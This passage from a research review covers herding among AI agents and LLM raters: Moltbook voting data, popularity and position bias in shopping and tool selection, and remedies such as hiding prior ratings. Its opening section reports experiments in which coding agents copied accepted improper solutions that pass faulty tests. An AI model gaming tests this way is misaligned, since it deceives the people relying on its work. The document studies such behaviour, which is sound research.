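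In teams that built up their own records, 94% of agents that saw an accepted improper solution submitted one too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of this gap may come from the problems themselves, since problems that invite improper solutions would have more of them in their records. A later experiment avoided this difficulty by controlling what each record contained. Seeing one accepted improper solution raised the rate of improper submissions from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model that Vaid used most, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied one and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

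Although the agents were writing code rather than rating it, the label influenced them much as a visible rating might. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 improper solutions, yet 34% of the agents that then saw these solutions submitted improper ones of their own. Approval encouraged copying, but agents could also learn from the record how to pass the test, which may explain why many copied without approval.

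Improper solutions also spread through networks of 256 agents that saw their neighbours' code without any labels. On one problem, the share of agents submitting them rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents submitted one. The task can strongly affect how far a bad example spreads.

The effect carried over to a new problem if the agent stayed in the same conversation. When the new problem's record was empty, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted improper solution submitted an improper solution, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the influence therefore depended on what was still in the conversation.

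Training could make such an influence last longer. If a developer trained the next model on accepted submissions, its training examples would include the improper solutions, and starting a new conversation would not remove what it had learned from them. Vaid's experiments do not show whether this would cause lasting misbehaviour.

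## Moltbook: AI agents voting on AI agents' posts

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the agents, the items and the information the agents saw. Moltbook, a website that opened in late January 2026, provides data from outside the laboratory. It works like the discussion site Reddit, but only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote, while people watch. Votes there are extremely unequal. Herding could explain this, but so could several other causes, and no published study seems to have separated them by assigning votes at random.

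### How agents come to vote

Agents post in topic-based communities called submolts, where other agents can reply and vote posts up or down. Upvotes add to the author's karma, a reputation score, and the feed can rank posts by votes. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the agents are also used elsewhere, for example as personal assistants or coding tools.

The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent active on its owner's computer and wakes it at set intervals. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains that once the owner has installed Moltbook as an add-on, the agent regularly downloads a file called heartbeat.md from the site's server and follows it step by step. On 5 February, the site shortened the interval from a few hours to 30 minutes. Whoever edits this file can change the behaviour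 of thousands of agents at once. Around 1 March, a new version included an instruction not to post just because time had passed, and the number of posts per day fell by about half.

Until then, the checklist had no voting step, although another file recommended upvoting good posts. The new version added an instruction to "upvote every post or comment you genuinely enjoy". Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignore such advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. Their voting figures are only weak evidence for this. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%, and the data end four days after the change.

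### Votes on 1.3 million posts

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected posts and comments from the site's first 40 days:

| Measure | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Number collected | 1.3 million | 6.7 million |
| Upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |
| Average upvotes | 2.40 | 0.13 |
| Share with no upvote | 53.9% | 97.3% |

Downvotes on posts came to about 0.6% of upvotes, while on Reddit they typically make up 10–20% of votes. Poor posts on Moltbook therefore rarely lose points, so one that gets an undeserved early lead usually loses it only when other posts overtake it.

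The Gini coefficient for post upvotes was about 0.78. If every post had the same chance of receiving each vote, an average of 2.4 upvotes per post would give a coefficient of about 0.35 by luck alone and leave 9% of posts without an upvote. The actual coefficient is far higher, mostly because 53.9% of posts had no upvotes. Even if the remaining posts had shared the upvotes equally, the coefficient would have been 0.54.

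Figures from other samples are even higher. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites a crawl of nearly 100,000 posts with a Gini coefficient of 0.979, and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of the upvotes.

Karma is also more concentrated than post upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues give its Gini coefficient as 0.935 in some places and 0.966 in another. But karma may not come only from votes. The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points and only four posts. No post in the data had more than 7,858 upvotes, so four posts could have earned the agent at most about 31,000 points. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the top accounts received their karma outside the normal voting process.

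### A possible visibility loop

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that if votes reflected quality, features of the text should predict them. They found that upvotes had almost no correlation with word count (0.063) or with whether a post contained a link (0.018), each of which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The number of comments correlated more strongly with upvotes (0.317), accounting for about 10% of the variation.

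They suggest that this correlation reflects a visibility loop, in which a post that gets a few early upvotes moves up the feed, more agents see it and comment, and the extra attention brings more upvotes. As in other feeds sorted by votes, this loop could produce a popularity cascade even if agents ignored the scores.

The correlation is weak evidence for this. An interesting post might attract both comments and upvotes without any loop, and final totals don't show which came first. One post reportedly had 99,463 comments but only two upvotes, so a post can attract many comments without the votes that the loop requires. Some agents also don't use the ranked feed. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes a group of agents on Moltbook that were instructed to fetch the 25 newest posts, pick three that interested them, comment, and upvote whatever they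 found interesting. Early upvotes couldn't move a post up these agents' list, because it was sorted by date.

The weak correlations with length and links are also weak evidence of whether votes follow quality, because a long post may be padded and a link may be spam. Almost half of all links in the data led to a single site, clawhub.ai, which Zerhoudi and colleagues count as part of Moltbook's own infrastructure. So even votes that followed quality perfectly might have almost no correlation with either measure.

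Longer posts were more likely to receive a comment or an upvote. Only 16.6% of posts with ten words or fewer received either, compared with 84.8% of those with 500 words or more. A correlation between length and number of upvotes can fail to show a difference like this when most posts have no upvotes and a few have thousands.

Subject matter may also affect upvotes. In a sample of 357 posts about science and research, *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found that philosophical posts received 1.58 times as many upvotes as others, after adjusting for the attention each post had attracted. An independent condition would measure quality better, but it would have to hide comments and the author's karma as well as votes.

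### Eight months of votes and comments

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) followed the site for much longer in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. The October revision covers 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 agents, from 27 January to 6 October. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 during the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that, although agents still wrote about 10,000 posts a day.

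The number of comments per post has a heavy tail, meaning very large discussions are rare but much more common than if sizes clustered around an average. The fitted curve implies that about one in 17 posts with at least 100 comments has 1,000 or more, though a curve that drops faster at the far end fits somewhat better. Human sites show similar patterns. De Marzo and colleagues attribute these patterns to agents that follow majorities and favour popular content, citing their other research. The distribution doesn't test that explanation, because posts that differed greatly in appeal could also produce a heavy tail.

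On Moltbook, average upvotes grow as the number of comments raised to the power 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes. On Reddit, upvotes grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments.

De Marzo and colleagues tested four explanations for the slower growth, and none of them accounted for it. Downvotes were too rare to matter, at 0.31% of all votes. The exponent stayed below 1 among authors with similar karma or similar numbers of followers. Upvotes grew slightly faster in contentious discussions than in friendly ones, so disagreement did not explain it either. The fourth explanation was that votes stopped arriving while comments continued, but the exponent was even lower, at about 0.67, among posts of the same age.

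The finding is about how approval relates to discussion, so it neither confirms nor rules out herding. A test for herding would have to relate later votes to earlier ones. That requires detailed records from a post's first day, because a post had 99.4% of its 72-hour upvotes after 24 hours. But the researchers' crawler recorded each post only once a day, so an early cascade could have ended before the first reading.

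A post's upvotes correlated more strongly with its author's karma (rank correlation 0.483) than with the size of the discussion (0.321). Agents may favour authors with high karma, but authors who write better posts would also earn more karma. Part of the correlation is also automatic, because upvotes on a post add to its author's karma.

### What agents do after an upvote

Early votes could also have lasting effects by changing what agents post next. If approval led an agent to post more, or to repeat what had worked, a lucky first vote would affect which posts later raters could choose from. Two studies reached apparently opposite conclusions about this.

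Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents ignored feedback. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups, for example of ten, and picked out the highest-scoring 30% and the lowest-scoring 30% in each group. They then measured whether the next group was closer in meaning to the high-scoring posts and further from the low-scoring ones. On average it was neither, and shuffling the scores at random gave almost the same results.

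Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *MoltNet* that agents respond strongly to upvotes. For each agent, they calculated the share of its posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% for those with little.

The two results can both be true, since an agent could post more without changing its subject. But the evidence that upvotes increased posting is weak, because Feng and colleagues had no control group. If an agent's best post were equally likely to be any of its n posts, the expected share of its posts that came after the best one would be (n − 1)/(2n). That is 25% for an agent with two posts, 43% for one with seven and almost 50% for one with a hundred. So part of the gap between agents with high and low karma could arise because the high-karma agents had written more posts.

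That can't explain a share of 60%, but the site's history might. Around 5 February, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32%. Agents that joined early may have had their most successful posts before that drop and written most of their posts after it, whether or not they responded to votes.

Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of agents wrote posts less like their own profile descriptions after their most upvoted post. They interpret this as an effect of the reward. But agents moved away from their descriptions over time anyway, and Li and colleagues found no sign that they moved towards what others had upvoted.

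### Other sources of inequality

Moltbook has no parallel influence worlds to compare. Its unequal votes could reflect herding, but at least four other causes could also produce them. One is feed position, because votes can move a post up the feed, where more agents see it and may vote for it without following one another's judgements.

Posts also vary widely in quality. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64% of posts in the largest community, m/general, were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. That community held 63% of all posts, so these commands made up about 40% of all posts on the site. Independent raters would probably have ignored most of them too, leaving many posts without upvotes.

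Scripts can distort popularity as well. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that four accounts wrote 32% of all the comments in its data before the site intervened. In the longer data set, De Marzo and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of posts had about half of all the stored comments because of spam attacks, and they left those posts out of their analysis. An attack like this could give a post a large lead in comments even if no agent followed another's judgement.

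People can also act through their agents. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. An owner could use those agents to upvote a single post, making it look widely approved. A security flaw also let people post as any agent during the site's first days.

Researchers disagree about how to recognise human involvement. *The Moltbook Illusion* treats regular posting times as a sign of an autonomous agent and irregular ones as a sign of human prompting. By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents they examined also acted irregularly, in bursts far too fast for a person. One performed 58,995 actions, with a typical gap of 0.012 seconds between them. Scripts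 can therefore also produce irregular timing, so removing irregular accounts would not leave a clean sample of independent agents.

### A randomised first vote

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by randomly giving each new post an upvote, a downvote or no vote, as Muchnik and colleagues did with comments on a news site. Spam, human control and differences in quality would affect all three groups of posts about equally, so a lasting difference in later votes would have to come from the assigned vote.

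That difference would still combine two effects, because the vote changes both the score agents see and the post's place in a ranked feed. Moltbook's operators could separate them by hiding scores from a random half of agents while leaving the ranking unchanged. If the first vote still led to more votes from agents that couldn't see scores, feed position would be the likely cause.

*Good Question!* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers ask and answer questions. Over 121 days in 2022, the researchers aimed to give one or two upvotes to 9,600 new questions, with another 24,000 as controls. They later deleted the accounts they had used, which removed the artificial votes.

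Moltbook is large enough for such a test. Suppose 61% of posts normally receive an upvote, as in early March, and a false first upvote raises the share receiving another to 64%. An experiment with about 4,100 posts per group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At the October rate, agents write that many posts in a day or two. The experiment would need more posts if a few owners controlled many of the voters.

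The closest published experiments use simulated sites. *OASIS* (2024) describes a copy of Reddit with 3,600 agents running on Llama 3 8B, a small, older model. The researchers gave real Reddit comments an initial like, an initial dislike or neither. After an initial like, the final scores were close to those from the experiment with people. After an initial dislike, the agents tended to add dislikes or give fewer likes, whereas people had largely corrected the false vote. The simulated Reddit also ranked content by a popularity score, so some of the difference may have arisen because agents saw the disliked comments less often.

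A more recent test found no average effect. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Cascade*, showed a comment about extending library hours during exams, along with its current score, to twelve agents in turn. The score started at 0, +1 or −1. Across five repetitions with each of eight models, an initial upvote made no difference to later upvotes in 30 of 40 comparisons, increased them in five and reduced them in five.

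In the run that Zheng and colleagues describe in detail, all twelve agents upvoted the comment whatever its starting score. An initial upvote can't increase approval that is already at 100%, so this run could not have detected herding towards a popular comment. A better test would use a post that about half of agents would upvote when voting independently. Moltbook should have many such posts, since its agents often leave posts without any vote.

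## Automated ranking: popularity counts in recommendation, shopping and tool choice

Recommenders, online shops and tool directories hold far more items than a person or an AI agent can examine, so software has to rank them. Ranking them by popularity creates a feedback loop. An item's approval count sets its position, which affects how many raters examine it, and only those raters can approve it and raise its count.

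Suppose a rater examines the item in first place with probability e₁ and the item in second place with probability e₂. Of the raters who examine them, shares q₁ and q₂ approve. With each new rater, the leader's count grows by e₁q₁ on average and the other item's by e₂q₂, so the second item gains on the leader only if

q₂/q₁ > e₁/e₂.

If the first-place item is examined five times as often as the second, the second needs more than five times the leader's approval rate to be expected to catch up. Once 20% of examiners approve the leader, even an item that every examiner approves can't be expected to catch up from second place.

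A shortlist makes this worse. Many systems search a large collection with one program and pass a few candidates to an LLM, which reads only those. Suppose the shortlist has five places, and the fifth and sixth items differ by one approval. In a long sorted list, the sixth item might be examined a few times less because of that difference. With the shortlist it is never examined, so its count stays where it is, however good it is. The few raters who settled the early order therefore determine which items everyone else can approve. In van de Rijt's experiment with people, a barrier of this kind kept some poor options in front.

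Longer shortlists can also reduce accuracy. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), from Meta Platforms, tested lists of tools that software had ranked by relevance to a request. A fixed list of five leaves out any suitable tool ranked sixth or lower. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from shorter lists of varying length, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five.

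### Thirty approvals against eight

A count also doesn't show how many chances an item has had to be approved. Suppose raters examined output A 60 times and approved it 30 times, and examined output B 10 times and approved it 8 times. Ranking by count puts A first, 30 to 8, but ranking by approval rate puts B first, 80% to 50%.

B's rate is less certain because it comes from only ten examinations. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 62% for A and from 49% to 94% for B. If every approval rate was equally plausible beforehand, there is about a 96% chance that B's true rate is higher. This is less reassuring if B was singled out from many outputs for its high rate, because among 50 outputs with a true rate of 50%, about three would get at least 8 approvals out of 10 by luck.

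Ranking by approval count would do little to show which output is better. If A gets 90 of the next 100 examinations because it is in first place, and both outputs keep their current approval rates, A's lead grows from 22 approvals to 59. B would need more than 38% of the examinations to start closing the gap. Ranking by approval rate has a different fault, since an output with one approval from one examination would rank first.

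The system can resolve this by reserving some examinations for items that few raters have seen. Suppose B gets 50 of them, bringing its total to 60, the same as A's. If B's true rate is 80%, it should then have about 48 approvals, and its interval narrows to between 68% and 88%, entirely above A's. If its true rate is only 40%, it should have about 28, and A returns to first place. In that case the check loses about five approvals, because A would have received 25 from the same 50 examinations and B received 20.

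With thousands of new outputs, this adds up, so a system might reserve one examination in ten for them. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing that agents that choose tools keep only the relevant ones and then pick one at random. This gives every relevant tool the same exposure but ignores evidence about which one works best. At the rates above, choosing between A and B at random would earn approval 65% of the time, compared with 80% for always choosing B.

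### What a claim of popularity is worth

The strength of the loop depends on how AI systems respond to counts and positions. *Bias Beware* (Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) tested claims of popularity by giving five models lists of ten products, such as coffee machines or cameras, and asking for suggestions. In some runs, one product's description included a claim that it was a best-seller, or something similar. The researchers ran each version 100 times, shuffling the list every time.

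For coffee machines, the claim raised the recommendation rate by 11 to 20 percentage points in four of the models. In the fifth, Mistral Large 2, it only moved products higher in the list of suggestions. A blunter sentence written by marketing experts, "This is the most popular choice among customers!", raised the rate by 22 to 40 points. These averages overstate the typical effect because they include only products whose rate changed significantly. The subtler claim significantly changed the rate for three to eight of the ten coffee machines, depending on the model.

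Products that the models seldom recommended gained the most. In a test with real laptops from Amazon, the claim raised the share of runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended three of them from 12% to 30%, from 2% to 13% and from 12% to 32%. A false claim could therefore make the models recommend an obscure product much more often. True claims would mostly be about products that already lead, which have less room to gain. Telling the models to consider only the products' features made little difference.

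Recommendation rates can't rise above 100%, so they measure strong claims poorly. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the claims in money instead. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They also balanced which product came first. The table gives the price increase each claim could offset for headphones. Jev, like the typed decision models, returns probabilities instead of text.

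| Claim | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice" | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% | 15.4% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with 10,000 customers every time. But it also chose a product with a neutral extra sentence almost every time, and a 2% price increase canceled that advantage. When two options are otherwise the same, almost any difference can decide the choice, so a high choice rate doesn't prove that a claim has a strong effect.

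The jump between 1,000 and 10,000 customers may be a response to the word "best-seller" rather than the number, because the stronger claims include both. The figures also depend on how sensitive each model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing the products with the two strongest claims at more than double the price, but it hardly reacted to prices in general.

### Review counts and the top row

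For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, each with a review count, as on a real shopping page. They used eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 versions of the page for each kind. In every version they shuffled the positions and randomly changed the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. Three AI agents each picked one product to buy.

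From their estimates, we can work out how each change would affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time:

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

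For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row mattered much more than doubling its number of reviews. A shop that awarded its badge to best-selling products would give the leader another large advantage.

The agents bought from pages the researchers had set up, so no purchase changed a review count. But the estimates suggest roughly what would happen if every purchase added one review. In the fitted model, the odds of choosing a product are proportional to its review count raised to a power of 0.42 for Claude, 0.50 for Gemini and 0.74 for GPT-4.1. Because all three powers are below 1, one product's early lead over an equally good one would fade if review counts were all that mattered, as it does in an urn with weaker feedback than Pólya's.

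Sorting the page by reviews changes the outcome. Suppose two products are equally good, and the one with more reviews always gets the top row, which multiplies its odds by m. If the leader has r times as many reviews as the other product, the odds that the next buyer of either one picks the leader are m × rᵇ. The ratio settles when these odds equal r, which gives

r = m^(1/(1 − b)).

For Gemini, m is 1.4 and the leader ends up with about twice as many reviews as an otherwise equal product. For Claude, m is 3.4 and the ratio is about 8. For GPT-4.1, m is 2.8, but the ratio is about 55 because GPT-4.1 responds more strongly to the reviews themselves. Once the counts are large, a better product can overtake the leader only if agents would prefer it by odds of more than m to 1 when both had the same count and position.

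These ratios are only illustrative, because the researchers varied review counts modestly and the calculation extends the pattern much further. The calculation does show that an agent can respond to counts weakly enough for the effect of luck to fade, yet still lock in an early leader when the counts also control the layout.

The best position varied with the model. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Claude preferred the middle two. When Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain ranked list, Claude and GPT-4.1 favoured first place and Gemini favoured third. Telling the models to ignore position only slightly reduced these preferences. Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference moved from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced the preview version with the official release. A model update could therefore also change which products a loop favours.

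### How agents choose tools

Agents often pick tools, such as a weather service or an email sender, from a list of names and short descriptions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two identical tools and added a claim to the description of one. When that description included "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide", GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 57.9% of cases and the other in 45.0% (it could use both). A claim of over 10,000 stars on GitHub, where developers share code and star projects they like, had a smaller effect (57.0% against 51.2%). Claims about user numbers had almost no effect on the small model Qwen2.5-7B.

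The size of the claimed user count made little difference. GPT-4.1 used the tool with the claim 1.25 times as often as the other tool when the claim was 10,000 users, and 1.27 times as often when it was 10 million. A feedback loop driven by the counts would require the model to favor a tool more as its count grew. These results show little sign of that, although a model might respond more to the numbers if both tools displayed them.

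List order had a much larger effect. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second tool correctly. The favoured position varies by model. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), one model favoured the first of two identical tools by about 72 percentage points, while Claude favoured the second.

Newer models are still influenced by the order in which tools are listed. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models in August and September 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models chose between tools that did the same job but differed in one feature, such as the name or the inputs the tool accepts. When only the names differed, the models often chose the first tool on the list. But when a request included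 a person to copy in on an email, and only one tool could do that, all five models chose that tool even when it was listed second.

Position therefore matters most when the options look equally suitable, which is common in large directories. Li and colleagues found 169 tools called "send_email" in one collection. The models in their study did little or no reasoning before choosing, so agents that reason at length may depend less on the order.

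Similar order effects appear when agents choose among offers from other agents. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a simulated marketplace in which agents favored the first proposal so strongly that responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that quality did.

### Popularity learned in training

A popular tool can also benefit without any visible popularity count, if models learn about it in training. Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small Qwen model extra training on text that repeatedly described a single service, and this strengthened the model's bias towards that provider. Widely used tools presumably appear in more of the code and documentation used to train models. If agents then write more code with those tools, the next models may learn an even stronger preference for them.

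The evidence from software packages is consistent with this but can't establish it, because popular packages may simply be better or easier to use. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) examined the packages that models recommended for programming questions. The median package had between 5,471 and 8,528 GitHub stars, depending on the model. But agents working on real projects choose more widely than these star counts might suggest, since *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) counted 3,988 different packages in 7,888 sets of code changes proposed by agents.

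If a directory ranks packages by popularity, the choice of count can change the order substantially. According to *ADK Arena* (2026), which compares frameworks for building agents, AutoGen was third by stars but 13th by downloads, while Anthropic's framework was second by downloads with only 3,300 stars. Some downloads come from automated systems that fetch the same software repeatedly, so a package can climb a download ranking without anyone new choosing it.

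### When choices change the counts

The experiments with shopping agents and tools measured one choice at a time, so the long-run effect has to be inferred, as in the calculation with review counts.

Of the experiments with AI agents covered so far, those on song recommendations, the question-and-answer site and the simulated microblog let choices feed back into the counts. Only the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues also compared a list sorted by popularity with one in random order. In 12 of the 13 models, all but Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorting moved the recommendations further from the independent result, by 65% on average. Part of this increase may come from the prompt, which told agents that the songs were in order of popularity.

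Two field experiments with software packages found no sign that higher popularity counts lead to more downloads, though such feedback is possible in real markets. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, started with 622 new Python packages and asked people they knew to star a random 100 of them on GitHub. For 25 of those, they also bought 50 stars each. The median number of stars rose from 0 to between 20 and 65, but after three months they detected no effect on downloads. In the second experiment, they used a script to raise the median download count from about 20 to 100, and again found no effect on later downloads.

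Developers have good reasons to discount stars, since fake stars are cheap to buy, and developers can inspect the code and have to deal with the problems a bad package causes. Shen and Sood accept that adding more stars might have had an effect, and that their experiments could have missed small effects. They also excluded downloads by known bots, so the results concern people's choices and not those of AI agents. The experiments also didn't test the full ranking loop, in which a higher star count brings a package more attention, because Shen and Sood added too few stars to put any package on GitHub's trending page.

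## Ways to keep ratings independent and to test for cascades

The owner of a rating pipeline can guard against cascades by changing what raters see, when they see it, or which models do the rating. The evidence for these remedies is uneven, and much of it comes from experiments in which models answered questions instead of rating outputs.

| Remedy | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
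| Hide prior ratings | AI raters and people | Loses any useful information in them |
| Record a first judgement before showing others | AI agents answering questions | A second call for each rating |
| Delay the counts | Mathematical models only | Early raters get no help |
| Randomise order | AI raters and people | Raters spend more time on weak items |
| Mix different models | AI raters, but for shared errors and not for cascades | Weaker judges, and labelled examples to choose them |
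| Use reasoning | AI raters and AI agents answering questions | More tokens and slower ratings |

### Hiding prior ratings

Hiding earlier scores from a rater prevents it from anchoring on them. Software can still store the scores and combine them at the end, so hiding them takes no extra computing. Kapetanovic and colleagues call removing the scores from the rater's view the direct safeguard wherever the workflow allows it.

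Leaving an earlier score visible and telling the judge to ignore it can work on one task and fail on another, so an owner who relies on such a warning has to test it on each task. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1. On one summary, low earlier scores cut the average mark by 0.43 without the warning and by 0.46 with it. On the messaging company's data, a wrong earlier label reduced accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without the warning and had no measurable effect with it. Asking the model to assess each criterion step by step increased the drop on the summary to 0.63 and used 18% more tokens.

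If raters must see one another's votes, removing the names may help. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models followed their peers more often when ballots included names.

### Recording a first judgement

Raters can also commit to a verdict before they see anyone else's. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tested this with groups of three agents running on Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model. On a set of multi-step reasoning questions, accuracy rose by 3.3 percentage points when every agent drafted an answer before the discussion. It rose by 7.4 points when agents saw only one another's previous solutions and had no conversation. It fell by 6.4 points when agents saw one another's reasoning but not the final answers.

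Recording a rater's first judgement does little to prevent herding if the rater can replace it later. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, each model's first answer was still in the conversation when the model saw its peers' answers, yet unanimous wrong groups overturned most of the correct first answers. To keep votes independent, a pipeline should count the first verdict and treat a later change only as a sign that the output needs a closer look. It should also include a control in which raters look again without seeing other verdicts, because a second look alone produced most of the added agreement on Shu's panel.

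### Delaying the counts

Banerjee argued for keeping the first few people from seeing one another's choices. By the same reasoning, a rating system could hide the tally until an item has enough independent ratings. There seems to be no direct test of this on AI raters or on people, but the basic cascade model can be used to estimate the benefit. If each rater's impression is right two times in three, a queue of raters who see the tally from the start settles on the wrong verdict 29% of the time. Hiding the tally from the first ten raters reduces this to about 12%, and hiding it from the first twenty reduces it to about 5%.

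Almost all of that improvement comes from the hidden votes. Once the tally appears, everyone follows a lead of two or more, so the owner could stop after the twentieth rating with little loss. The calculation also assumes independent errors, which LLM judges don't have.

How long counts stay hidden should depend on the number of ratings per item, not the number of raters. In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, each song had been read only 2.5 times on average after the first 30 agents. Hiding the counts from those agents would still have left the next one a very noisy ranking to follow.

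### Randomising order

Shuffling a list for each rater stops an early leader from also getting the best position. But the counts still influence raters, as the song experiment showed. Shuffling also makes raters spend more of their time on weak items.

Order also affects judges that compare two answers. Yang and colleagues found that reversing the answers changed 32.0% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and 14.7% of those from MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate judge. Choosing the order at random requires no extra calls and turns a consistent bias into noise. Running every comparison both ways shows which verdicts depend on order, but doubles the number of calls. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), AI agents score one another's answers in shuffled order with identities hidden.

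### Mixing different models

Mixing models might weaken a cascade, but Hashemi and colleagues have not tested that. The evidence so far concerns shared mistakes.

Choosing judges from different companies does not ensure that their ratings are independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time on one test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier judges raised its effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, because strong and weak models shared few errors. The mixed panel of eleven was less accurate than the three-company panel on the first test (91.5% against 93.3%) but more accurate on a second dataset (71.3% against 68.0%).

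*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), adding an auditor from another model family did not reduce shared errors. Pairing a model that was reluctant to commit to an answer with a decisive one did reduce them, though the comparison involved only six set-ups.

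It therefore makes more sense to choose judges by measuring how differently they err. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of models selected for measured diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks than other equally capable groups. On the hardest benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but they also gave 1.2 fewer right answers and left 5.5 more questions unanswered.

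### Resisting peers and heeding them

A remedy that stops a model from following wrong peers may also stop it from following right ones. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo measured both effects in 23 open models. Resistance is the share of right answers a model keeps when four peers all give the same wrong answer. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers it corrects when all four give the right one. On the MMLU exam questions, the models started with a resistance of 74.9% and a receptivity of 59.6%. The table shows how many percentage points each remedy added to or removed from these two scores.

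| Remedy | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| Have one peer give a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Tell the model to focus on the question and the facts | +5.1 | −5.8 |
| Tell the model it is a confident, independent expert | +4.5 | −9.5 |
| Tell the model to switch only for a specific reason | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Tell the model to reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 | −15.3 |
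| Ask the model to reason step by step before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

All but the last of these lie close to a single line, on which more resistance means less receptivity. To avoid this trade-off, Hussain and Nielbo had written the instruction about specific reasons, but it failed too. They attribute this to confident peers looking the same in the prompt whether they are right or wrong. An instruction can make the model rely more on its own answer, but doesn't help it identify when it should.

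Reasoning can provide new evidence if the model can work out the answer. In the 20 MMLU subjects where answers can be derived, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It did not significantly change either measure in the 37 subjects that depend mostly on recall, and the overall gains in the table are too small to be statistically significant.

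On the other two tests, reasoning increased resistance but reduced receptivity, as the instructions did. On SimpleQA, resistance rose by 5.9 points and receptivity fell by 7.3, since there is little to derive in a question about a date or a name. On the difficult science questions in GPQA, resistance rose by 4.7 points and receptivity fell by 10.0. Those answers can often be derived, but the models got only 37% of them right on their own, so their derivations were often wrong.

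Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the pattern, which weakens the evidence. Someone who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, but a new set of questions would be a better test.

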